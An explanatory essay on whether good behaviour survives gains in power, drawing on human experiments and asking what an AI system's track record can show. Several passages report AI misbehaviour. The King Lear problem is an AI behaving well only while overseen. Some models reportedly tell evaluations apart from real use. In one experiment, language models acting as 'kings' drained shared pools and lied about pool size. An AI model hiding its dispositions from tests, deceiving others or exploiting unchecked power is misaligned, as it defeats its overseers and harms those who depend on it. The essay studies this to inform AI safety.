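# Does good conduct survive a gain in power? Evidence from people and institutions, and its bearing on AI

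## The question and three ways power can change conduct

Whether power makes people behave worse is an old question that several disciplines have studied. Psychologists have given volunteers small amounts of power and observed how they used it. Economists have modelled employees whom nobody can supervise, and political scientists have counted the generals who overthrew governments and the presidents who left office at the end of their terms. For anyone about to give power to someone else, the most important version of the question concerns a subordinate that has behaved well for years under a superior who could correct, demote or dismiss it. Once the superior can no longer do any of these things, what should they expect from the subordinate, knowing only how it behaved before?

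Shakespeare's King Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding and show their contempt for him once the kingdom is theirs. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named a problem in testing artificial intelligence after the play. An AI system may behave well while humans control it, and nobody can run a clean test of how it would behave once they no longer did. He compared this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and the cars put out up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. A regulator can test a car on the road, but nobody can responsibly offer an AI system a real chance to disempower humanity to see whether it accepts. People and institutions, however, have gained power over their superiors many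 times, and historians recorded much of what happened next.

### Terms

*Power* is the ability to get one's way even when others object. *Leverage* is the power a subordinate has over a superior because the subordinate holds weapons, information or expertise, or would be hard to replace. For example, the only technician who understands a firm's payroll system has leverage over its directors.

Economists speak of a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out and may have other aims. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The AI company Anthropic borrows only the first term. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of the character it wants its model Claude to have, uses "principals" for the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf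 it should act.

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. One person might tell the truth whenever a lie could be discovered, while another tells the truth regardless. Both have stable dispositions, and they behave alike as long as lies could be discovered. A gain in power can remove that risk, so conduct can change without any change in the agent.

### Release, change and selection

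That last possibility is *release of constraint*, in which penalties or obstacles fall away but the agent's values stay the same. A sales representative files honest expense claims while the accounts department checks his receipts. When the firm makes him a director, the department stops reading his claims, and he starts charging family dinners to the company, as he would have liked to do all along.

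Release can occur even if the agent was never waiting for its overseers to look away, because the obstacle removed may be the agent's own lack of skill. MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, gives the example of developers who want an AI never to find out that the Earth is round. As the AI gets smarter, it picks up more ways of working out truths from faint hints, and eventually it works out that one.

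In a *change of values*, holding power alters what the agent wants or notices. Suppose a nurse resents last-minute changes to the rota. The hospital promotes her to ward manager, and two years later she makes such changes every week and no longer notices that they bother her staff. On the day of her promotion, she would have sincerely said that she would never do this. She had not been holding back a wish to do it until she had the power.

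*Selection* means that people who reach power already differ from those who do not, without power changing anyone. For example, the one neighbour willing to chair the residents' association may be someone who already enjoyed telling people where to park. *What is malevolence?* (2024), an essay on traits such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism, argues that people high in these traits may want power more, get it more often and keep it longer. Some of the evidence is thin. In a German survey it cites, which questioned 1,526 adults in 2013 and again in 2015, those higher in the self-promoting side of narcissism in 2013 were somewhat more likely to supervise other people in 2015. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.13), the hostile side of narcissism showed no such effect, and the data were self-reported.

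People confuse the three because each ends with a powerful person behaving badly, but they would lead to different results under different arrangements.

| | If power went to people by lot | If the checks came back | What a good record from the weak period is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of constraint | Conduct still gets worse | Conduct recovers | Something, if the agent sometimes thought nobody was watching |
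| Change of values | Conduct still gets worse | Conduct stays worse, at least for a while | Little, because the change had not happened yet |
| Selection | The powerful behave much like everyone else | The same people remain, with the same traits | A lot, if the traits show early |

The remedies also differ. Auditing the director's expenses works, but a shorter term in the job might do more good for the ward manager than auditing her rota, which may only annoy her. The residents' association needs a better way of finding candidates. Most real cases are mixtures, because an organisation that promotes an ambitious person usually also stops checking that person's expenses.

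### From the average person to AI

The plainest version of the argument connecting this question to AI comes from a reader's comment under *What is malevolence?*. The commenter thought that most people become much worse when nobody punishes them. If developers make AI systems as decent as the average person, and these systems later grow too powerful for humans to punish, humans would be in the position of much weaker groups in history and could expect to be treated similarly, "which is to say, not very well."

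Here, release of constraint is enough to change conduct. This can happen without anyone becoming corrupt, and even if the developers succeed by the standard of ordinary human decency. As evidence, the commenter cited the enclosures in England, where a whole elite made the poor poorer to enrich itself, and colonialism, which decent people in the colonising countries did not stop for centuries.

Another participant replied that character still mattered. Between 1.5 and 15 million people died under King Leopold II's personal rule of the Congo, whereas William Bentinck, as governor in India, abolished the burning of widows. The original commenter answered that colonial rule lasted about as long as it was profitable, and that a similar pressure would affect which AI systems get built and succeed. The argument began with release, but this last step implicitly adds selection.

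The Congo example shows that the character of whoever holds power can change the death toll enormously. But the commenter's point was about whether the weaker party comes out well, and the example does not show that it does. The argument is weak in its first premise, that most people become much worse when unpunished. A list of history's great crimes cannot establish how many people become worse or by how much. If most people become only slightly worse, the conclusion is much weaker.

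Another question is whether AI systems resemble people in the relevant way, and answering it requires a rough idea of how developers make them. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine what text it produces in response to other text. Developers begin with more or less random weights. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of behaving. Developers then train it further on examples of the conduct they want, and by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.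 The stages can overlap. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude on chat transcripts about ethical dilemmas, on reward-based exercises, and on invented documents that resemble pretraining text but describe AIs behaving admirably. Developers usually fix the weights before letting people use the model, so what a user types affects the reply but not the weights. As Karnofsky stresses, nobody in this process writes the model's motives as code, and developers mostly cannot identify them afterwards by inspecting the weights.

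### The opposing view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejected the comparison between AI and humans in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He described corruption by power as a specific biological adaptation. In his account, human revolutionaries sincerely believe they will rule better than the tyrant, then rule for their own benefit, because ancestors who did the same left more descendants. Genes build the particular brain circuits that support this tendency. A well-designed AI would not have those circuits, so he argued that it would be as odd for the AI to become corrupt as for its transistors to start bleeding.

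This is a good argument against a change of values, but it leaves the other two routes open. An AI that never cared about people could mistreat them without any change in its values, and Yudkowsky was writing about a "Friendly AI", one whose designers had already got its values right. He does worry about the other routes, and *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the companion site to his later book with Nate Soares, warns that a real opportunity to betray humans differs fundamentally from any laboratory setting. Training methods have also changed since 2008. Nobody designs a language model's motives circuit by circuit, and developers pretrain it on a large amount of human writing, including a great deal about ambition and revenge. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of this pretraining, and they concede that any given version could have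 harmful values.

Evolution might also shape AI systems if they compete and those that seek power and resources spread. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this kind of natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find the argument "not compelling as it stands", because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and a process that involves selection need not produce animal-like drives.

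The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether the average person is the right standard for judging an AI's safety. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that safety depends mostly on an AI's motivation to reject options for going rogue, which concerns its actions more than distant outcomes. An AI could be quite alien in its other concerns and still reject such options much more reliably than most people would. Whether training can produce such reliability is a separate question.

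In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes asks what would happen if engineers deliberately built something like human social motives into a future, brain-like AI. One worry is that human decency depends on some chance, however slim, of getting caught. Byrnes considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, and he reports that when he is tempted to say something false, he finds himself imagining being caught and the shame that would follow. A superintelligent system could devise lies whose discovery was practically unthinkable, so it would never imagine being caught, and nothing else would hold it back.

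When he looks at his own case again, he finds that the explanation does not quite fit. He dreads discovery even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. A simple fear of disapproval would produce neither. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest, and that the image of getting caught is mostly a by-product. People can also be guided by what they imagine Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, though neither will report them. He decides that some virtuous motives do survive extreme imbalances of power, but only under the right conditions. One man's introspection is weak evidence about people in general, let alone machines, but it does show why one would want to know whether any agent's good conduct depends on the chance of discovery.

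### What a good record can show

A small calculation shows how much we can learn about that from past behaviour. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The *committed* type behaves well for its own reasons and will continue to after it gains power. The *conditional* type behaves well because it expects to be corrected if it doesn't. While weak, the committed type acts well 99% of the time. The conditional type does so 95% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges whether anyone is looking.

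By Bayes' rule, each good act multiplies the odds in favour of the committed type by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. One good act is next to worthless. A hundred independent ones multiply the odds by

(0.99/0.95)^100 ≈ 62,

so the superior should now think the committed type about 62 times as likely as the conditional one, a probability of roughly 98%. Bad acts count for far more. A single slip divides the odds by five, and it takes about 39 good acts to make up for it.

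If the committed and conditional types slip equally often, good acts don't change the odds between them, however many we observe. If the conditional type is more careful because it knows what is at stake, and acts well 99.9% of the time against the committed type's 99%, then a hundred good acts in a row multiply the odds in favour of the conditional type by about 2.5.

The difference affects how often the superior should expect good conduct. Suppose the conditional type acts well only 20% of the time once it has power. After the same spotless record, the superior can expect good conduct on about 98% of occasions if the odds are 62 to 1 against that type, but on only about 60% if the odds are still even.

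So a record of good conduct is informative to the extent that opportunists make mistakes that reveal them, and some AI systems are getting better at avoiding such mistakes. According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP), some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that could do this perfectly would pass every test whether or not it was an opportunist.

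The odds also depend on the hundred good acts being independent. If they were ten situations, each repeated ten times with the same result, the odds would reach only about 1.5 to 1. A language model may hold millions of conversations, but many of them resemble one another, and few if any resemble a real chance to escape control. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls situations where going rogue could succeed "dangerous inputs", and ordinary use may contain none.

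Finally, the calculation assumes that an agent's type does not change. If holding power changes values, a committed agent can become a different type after the superior has finished counting its good acts, and no number of those acts shows whether it will. Finding out requires giving people power and observing their conduct.

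## Experiments that give people power

The nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton was thinking of popes and kings when he wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Psychologists and economists have since tested the idea in experiments, mostly with students.

David Kipnis ran an early test in 1972, described in MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013). Twenty-eight business students supervised workers on a simulated task. Half could give raises, dock pay or transfer people, and the other half could only persuade. The supervisors with powers used them, and relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. Afterwards, they rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did and tended to attribute the workers' efforts to pay. Only 35% wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a Coke, against 79% of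 the supervisors without powers.

A supervisor who gets results by offering raises may well conclude that people only work for raises. If that is what happened, the change in values was mild, and using the powers was enough to produce it, even in supervisors who had not looked down on workers beforehand. But Kipnis's experiment was tiny, and MacLellan, who searched the literature and wrote to specialists, found no replication in four decades. His own attempt was a pilot with 28 leadership attempts. Supervisors hardly used their powers, and he saw no obvious difference in how the two groups rated their workers. The pilot is too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but it doesn't support it either.

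Kipnis's design has a great advantage over historical evidence because the experimenter assigned power at random. This rules out selection, so any difference between the powerful and the rest, beyond chance, must come from the power or from something the experimenter changed along with it.

### Leaders who set their own pay

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports the most careful experiment of this kind. It defines a leader as having more power if more people depend on the leader's decision, or if the leader has more options to choose from. This definition comes from *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), a review which noted that power often brings a sense of entitlement but that its effects are not always bad.

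In the first study, the researchers recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 of them to be leaders. Each leader played a *dictator game*, making one anonymous decision about how to divide real money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders had one or three followers, and could choose from either the first three options below or all four. The instructions did not use the words "prosocial" or "antisocial".

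| Option | Leader's points | One follower's points | Points for each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| Antisocial | +50 | −60 | −20 |
| Very antisocial | +150 | −180 | −60 |

The last three rows show changes from the default. Every selfish choice reduces total wealth, because the followers together lose six points for every five the leader gains.

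Bendahan and colleagues explained what they expected with a small model. Let *x* be how much the leader takes, *n* the most that other people would accept, and *p* the leader's power. The leader starts with *L*, gains *g* for each unit taken, and has a utility of

U(x) = L + g·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0).

Up to the norm, *n*, the leader can take more without guilt. Each unit beyond it brings in *g* but also causes guilt of *c(p)*. A leader for whom *c* is larger than *g* stops at the norm, and anyone else takes as much as possible. The crucial assumption is that *c* falls as power, *p*, rises. More power therefore leads some people who would have stopped at the norm to take as much as possible, even though each unit still brings in the same amount of money.

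As predicted, leaders with more power were more likely to choose selfishly. With three options to choose from, the estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% for leaders with one follower and 61% for leaders with three. With four options, it was 59% and 78%.

In the second study, 168 leaders each made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a "responsible leader" should choose, and announced the result. Only about 3% had picked the antisocial option. In the first stage, every leader had one follower and three options. The researchers then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers for the second stage and the very antisocial option for the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the original three options throughout.

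Among the leaders who had rejected the antisocial option in the poll, 47% of those with low power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. Those who took it broke a rule they had endorsed earlier in the session, after hearing in the announcement that nearly everyone else endorsed it too.

This is strong evidence that extra power made conduct worse, but it is less clear whether power numbed anyone's conscience. In the first study, adding followers spread the same loss over more people, so each victim lost 20 points instead of 60, and some leaders may have found this easier to accept. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but point out that an official who steals from the treasury also takes only a little from each taxpayer.

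The extra option has a similar difficulty. Suppose breaking the rule feels as bad to someone as losing 80 points, however much they take. They will refuse 50 points and accept 150 without any change in their conscience. The timing in the second study fits this explanation fairly well. The predicted chance that a high-power leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage went from 20% to 25% when the extra followers arrived, which could have been chance (p = .06). It then rose to 39% when the bigger prize was added.

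Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) later reused the first study's payoffs, in euros, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. As in the first study, leaders chose selfishly more often when the temptation was larger, but not when they had more followers. With three options, about a quarter chose selfishly, whether they had one follower (24%) or three (26%). With four options, about half did (53% with one follower, 47% with three).

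Giurge and colleagues also gave their leaders a standard test of moral reasoning, after telling them about their role but before they chose. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to general principles than leaders with one did in unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose. A few minutes of holding power seems to have changed how they thought, but this is one result from a modest sample. Leaders whose reasoning was less principled tended to choose more selfishly, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.18), and leaders with three followers were no more selfish overall.

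In both experiments, leaders were anonymous and could not be punished, whether they had little power or a lot. Over half of the low-power leaders in Bendahan's second study broke their own rule at least once. These experiments therefore show what happens when people who already face no penalty can take more, but not what happens when people stop facing penalties they used to face.

### Whether good character protects

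Several weeks before the second study, Bendahan and colleagues gave the participants a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that power affected them less than other leaders. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption.

That is a little too pessimistic. If honest and dishonest leaders get worse by about the same amount, the honest ones should still behave better, because they behaved better to begin with. An experiment with 168 leaders could also easily miss a moderate protective effect of honesty. But the result counts against the hope that honest people are immune to the effects of power.

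The paper's testosterone measurements come from saliva samples. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone. Because researchers can't randomly assign natural testosterone levels, this difference may be due to some other trait that is correlated with testosterone.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that the effect of feeling powerful depended on *moral identity*, which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's picture of themselves. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, as Acton would expect, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a situation,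 and people with a weak one less alert to it.

On this view, power amplifies the tendencies people already have. A 2001 experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, which MacLellan summarises, also fits this view. Students divided work between themselves and an absent person. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges gave the absent person more of the work, and those who felt responsible for others took more of it themselves.

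The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. In Bendahan's experiments, the only new option that power brought was a more selfish one. A leader who wanted to use extra power generously had no new way to do it, so the experiments could hardly have shown power improving anyone's conduct. A new manager, by contrast, can often do more good as well as more harm. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, which their survey measured but did not randomly assign. People who are both kind and confident might report feeling powerful without power having improved them.

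If power does amplify character, it matters who wants it. Nicole Mead and her colleagues found that giving people power increased their sense of entitlement and their willingness to exploit others, according to a University of Melbourne press release, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. This happened when power went to those who wanted it most. Outside the laboratory, those people often get it, so an experiment that appoints leaders by lot may underestimate how badly real leaders behave.

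### Feeling powerful and having power

Most psychological experiments on power don't give participants any real power. They usually rely on *priming*, in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone, or play the manager in an imaginary office, and then do another task. Giurge and colleagues, following Sturm and Antonakis, object that people who have just written about being in charge can guess what the experimenter is looking for and may act accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Priming also tests the effects of remembering or imagining power rather than having it.

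Giurge and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel as one of the studies showing an effect of power on moral thinking. Two years later, Stapel admitted to inventing data on a large scale. His admission does not show that the data in this study were invented, but nobody should rely on the study without an independent replication.

Much of this work is based on the approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. According to the theory, power makes people attend to rewards, feel good, think quickly and automatically, and act without holding back, while a lack of power makes them attend to threats, feel worse, think more carefully and restrain themselves. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis in Psychological Bulletin, pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples with almost 270,000 participants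 and found the theory well supported. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition, and it seemed to affect behaviour mostly through emotion.

A finding on that scale deserves some weight, though pooling many studies does not remove a flaw they share. The finding also doesn't settle whether power corrupts, because someone who acts without restraint may take the last biscuit or may jump into a river to save a stranger. If power mainly loosens restraint, its average effect on selfishness will depend on what people were restraining and on what the experimenter lets them do. That would explain why leaders act corruptly in experiments that offer them only new ways to take money, while results are mixed in experiments that leave room for generosity.

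### Bosses and kings

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) separated deciding last from deciding without limits, which usually come together when someone gains power.

Four students shared a pool of $120. For every $3 a player took out, that player received $1, and at the end all four split whatever was left. Taking $3 therefore earned a player 25 cents, because the player received $1 but lost 75 cents from their share of the remainder. Each of the other three also lost 75 cents. Everyone was tempted to take as much as possible, but all four would have been better off if nobody had taken anything.

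In the basic version, all four players chose at once, and each could take up to $30. In the second, one player, the *boss*, chose after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In the third, the last player was a *king*, who could take everything that remained. Each group played only once.

Groups with a boss, who decided last, did not leave significantly less in the pool than groups of equals, although with only eight groups of one kind and nine of the other, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Groups with a king left much less. The other players, whom the researchers called peasants, took about $50 between them, and the average king then took about $48 of the remaining $70. This made him about $4 richer and each of the three peasants about $12 poorer.

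The researchers also ran a second version with the same possible payoffs. Players started with their own money and could contribute some of it to a fund that tripled in value, and a king could take what the others had put in. These kings took an average of 63 cents from the fund. In the equivalent position in the first version, kings took $18 beyond the $30 allowed to everyone else. Kings had the same power in both versions, so its effect must have depended partly on whether they were taking from a common pool or taking money that other people had just given up.

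### Language models as kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) repeated the common-pool games with eleven language models. Four copies of the same model played together for up to twelve rounds. What remained in the pool doubled after each round, up to $120. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended. Borah ran each game five times per model. The first three columns of figures show the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

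| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Average rounds with a boss | Average rounds with a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
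| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The rows for GPT-5, Mistral and Gemma are the most instructive, because these models kept the pool going every time with a boss and never with a king. The same model played every role and its weights did not change, so neither selection nor a lasting change of values can explain the difference. Removing the limit caused it, either directly or through the peasants' reaction to a king.

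GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, the most it could, while its workers took about $9 each. The limit kept the pool alive, so the pool's survival was not evidence of the boss's restraint. GPT-4o's boss took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain in only about one round in twelve, and GPT-4o's king kept the pool alive. But a model's conduct as boss does not reliably predict its conduct as king. Gemini took more than its share in 85% of rounds as boss, but in only 8% as king.

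Some of these collapses seem to reflect poor play rather than greed. GPT-4o mini's king took almost the whole pool in the first round and earned about $25, while an ordinary player in that model's games between equals earned about $258 over twelve rounds. A shrewd, selfish king would have preserved the pool until the end and then emptied it. When Borah tested the models separately on the underlying reasoning, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount every time, so it could work out the answer but didn't act on it in the game.

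In a further version, the king first told the peasants how large the pool was. Across six of the models, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt included a note that the announcement did not need to be true, which comes close to suggesting a lie. Lying kings got a larger share, but in these six models the pool did not collapse significantly sooner than under kings who had no chance to lie. Gemini, however, went from surviving all five runs to surviving none.

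Five runs are very few, and they were not really independent, because in the main experiment Borah used a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable. Several models did almost the same thing each time. With more randomness, GPT-4o's king kept the pool alive in four of five runs instead of all five, and GPT-4o mini's still failed every time. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels also made little difference to these two models, the only ones Borah tested with the new labels.

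Other features of the prompts might matter more. The prompts gave each player a formula for its own payoff and told the king that it could take everything if it chose. A model could easily infer that the point was to score highly, even though the prompts did not tell it to maximise its earnings. Several of the models also date from 2024, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Greater capability does not necessarily help, since GPT-5's king did much worse than GPT-4o's.

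In simpler games, language models look kinder than people. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to split a sum of money with another participant. Most models usually split it evenly, whereas people in such games give away about 28% on average. But the results depended on the wording. Several models became more generous when given a longer system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away much more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". If an abbreviation can change how generous a model is, its behavior in any one game is not good evidence of a stable disposition.

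Borah also compared the models with the human kings and found GPT-4o's king closest, taking $17.40 in the first round against $18.16 for people. This appears to misread the earlier experiment, in which kings took $18.16 beyond the first $30. If so, the human kings took about $48, and GPT-4o's king looks far more restrained than they were.

Even that comparison makes GPT-4o look better than it should, because the human kings played only once and had no future rounds to protect. It is fairer to compare them with GPT-4o's last round. Its king took modest amounts for eleven rounds, including about $15 in the eleventh, then took around $75 in the last. It wrote in its reasoning that this was the final month, so there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. Mayors who cannot stand for re-election are in a similar position.

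## Obedience when cheating would go unpunished

A mayor in his last term no longer needs votes, but auditors and courts can still catch him. The story of the Ring of Gyges, in Plato's *Republic* from the fourth century BC, is about a man nobody can catch. A shepherd who serves the king of Lydia climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He arranges to go to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

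In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a ring that makes its wearer invisible. He predicts that a just man and an unjust man who each had such a ring would soon behave alike, because people are just only when they have to be. Glaucon does not believe this himself, but he wants to hear it properly refuted. He asks Socrates to show that a just man whom everyone takes for a villain, and who dies under torture, is still better off than an unjust man whom everyone admires.

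Socrates spends most of the rest of the book arguing that justice is a kind of health in the soul, in which reason governs anger and appetite. Someone who uses the ring to steal puts appetite in charge. Socrates thinks the tyrant, who can do whatever he likes, is the most wretched man, because he has cravings he can't satisfy and companions he can't trust. People therefore have reason to be just with or without the ring.

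Even if Socrates is right, he has shown only that the shepherd made a mistake, and many people might make the same one. He seems to have agreed, since he forbids the carefully chosen rulers of his ideal city to own land or gold. Glaucon predicted what people would do, and researchers can test a mild version of his prediction.

### Rolling a die in private

In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) gave students in Zurich a chance to lie for money without being caught. Each student rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The researchers paid one franc per point reported, except that a six earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but they invited students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the die left on the desk didn't reveal the first roll.

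We can't tell who lied in this experiment, but we can estimate how many people did. Suppose that 600 people take part. If all of them are honest, about 100 will report each number. Suppose instead that 40 report a six and 200 report a five. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, so those 40 are presumably honest, and the other 60 or so who rolled a six must have lied. The people who rolled a six are a random sample of the group, so we can estimate that about 40% of the whole group would be honest even after the worst roll. About 100 of the fives are genuine. The other 100 came from the 500 or so people who rolled something else, so at most about 20% of people would report the highest-paying number whatever they rolled.

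The real figures were close to these. Among 389 first-time participants, 25 reported a six, when about 65 should have rolled one. The researchers estimated that 39% were honest and that at most 22% lied to get the highest payoff. The 39% estimate is based on only 25 reports, so it could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction.

| Payment claimed (francs) | If everyone were honest | 389 first-time participants | 111 participants on their second visit |
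|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 52.3% |

Far more people claimed four francs than would have rolled a four with a fair die. Some of them must have lied but still given up a franc, perhaps because a four looks less suspicious than a five. Reluctance to take the full amount explains only a little of this restraint, because when 34 students could simply choose a payment, without reporting a die roll, 29 took all five francs.

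The students might still have worried about what the researchers would think of someone who claimed a five. In another version, each student took coins out of an envelope according to the roll and sealed the rest inside. Some left the sealed envelope on their desk, and others dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could tell who had taken what. Students who used the box took all five coins slightly more often (33% against 29%), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

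The last column of the table is less comforting. Of the students who happened to sign up for the experiment again, 77% claimed four or five francs on their second visit, compared with 52% on their first. One explanation is that some of the honest newcomers had not thought much about cheating. When the researchers asked other students to guess what people had reported, 12 of 41 newcomers expected every number to be equally common, as they would be if nobody lied. None of the 19 who had taken part before expected this. An agent can have a spotless record simply because it hasn't yet noticed an opportunity to cheat.

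However, the researchers estimated that at least a third of the students who returned for a second visit were honest even though they could cheat unpunished. They based this on the 25 students who claimed three francs or less on that visit, whose first reports were distributed almost exactly as honest rolls would be.

### How much people take

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants took 62 cents of each dollar they could have claimed. Honest reports would have earned them about 50 cents, so they took roughly a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made no difference. In studies where people reported a long series of coin tosses, fewer than one in twenty claimed to have won every time. Reports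 did not rise as people repeated the task, which suggests that the Zurich students changed between visits for some reason other than practice.

To find out why people hold back from lying, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the proportion of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points. A lie about winning is more believable when most people win. In another experiment, fewer people lied when a computer made the draw and the researchers could see the result. The findings best fit the explanation that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

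If someone gained the power to control what others can find out, they could lie and still look honest. The wish to look honest would then no longer hold them back, but the wish to be honest would remain unless power changed it.

*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combines 565 experiments, many from the same studies, in which people made 44,050 choices. In die-roll tasks, people took 30% of what they could have gained by lying. In *matrix tasks*, where people report how many number puzzles they have solved, they took 17%. The estimated share of liars was about half in both (52% and 48%), so the puzzle-solvers mostly told smaller lies. People were also more honest in field experiments than in laboratories. When Abeler, Becker and Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans at home and gave them a similar chance to lie for money, the reports were close to what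 honest people would have given.

Gerlach's averages do not show that half of all people are liars. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, examined some of the studies behind them. In one that counted as "everybody lied", participants had first chosen between a game in which they could cheat and a better-paid one in which they could not, so only would-be cheats had any reason to pick the first. Another study, which offered people a chocolate, counted as 48 separate experiments. A third tested 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom claimed either of the two highest payments. Honest reports of dice rolls would produce that result less than 1% of the time, so some of the nuns may have lied to their own disadvantage.

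Gerlach and his co-authors would have got a different average from experiments with a different mix of rewards and participants. They corrected two errors, which left the share of liars in die-roll tasks at about 50%, and agreed that the figure describes the experiments people happened to run. Journals have also retracted several papers on dishonesty after allegations of fraud. But so many separate teams have run die-roll experiments that the main pattern does not depend on any one of them. Many people lie when nobody can catch them, but few lie as much as they could. Contrary to Glaucon's view, a substantial minority do not lie at all, at least for small sums.

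### Lost wallets

A few francs from a research budget are a small temptation, and cheating a university may not feel like hurting anyone. *Civic honesty around the globe*, by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, used larger sums and apparent victims. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets into banks, hotels, post offices, theatres and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. They handed each wallet to an employee, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

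Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one. According to Scientific American, Maréchal and Cohn had not believed a similar result from a pilot study in Finland, and had told their assistant to triple the money.

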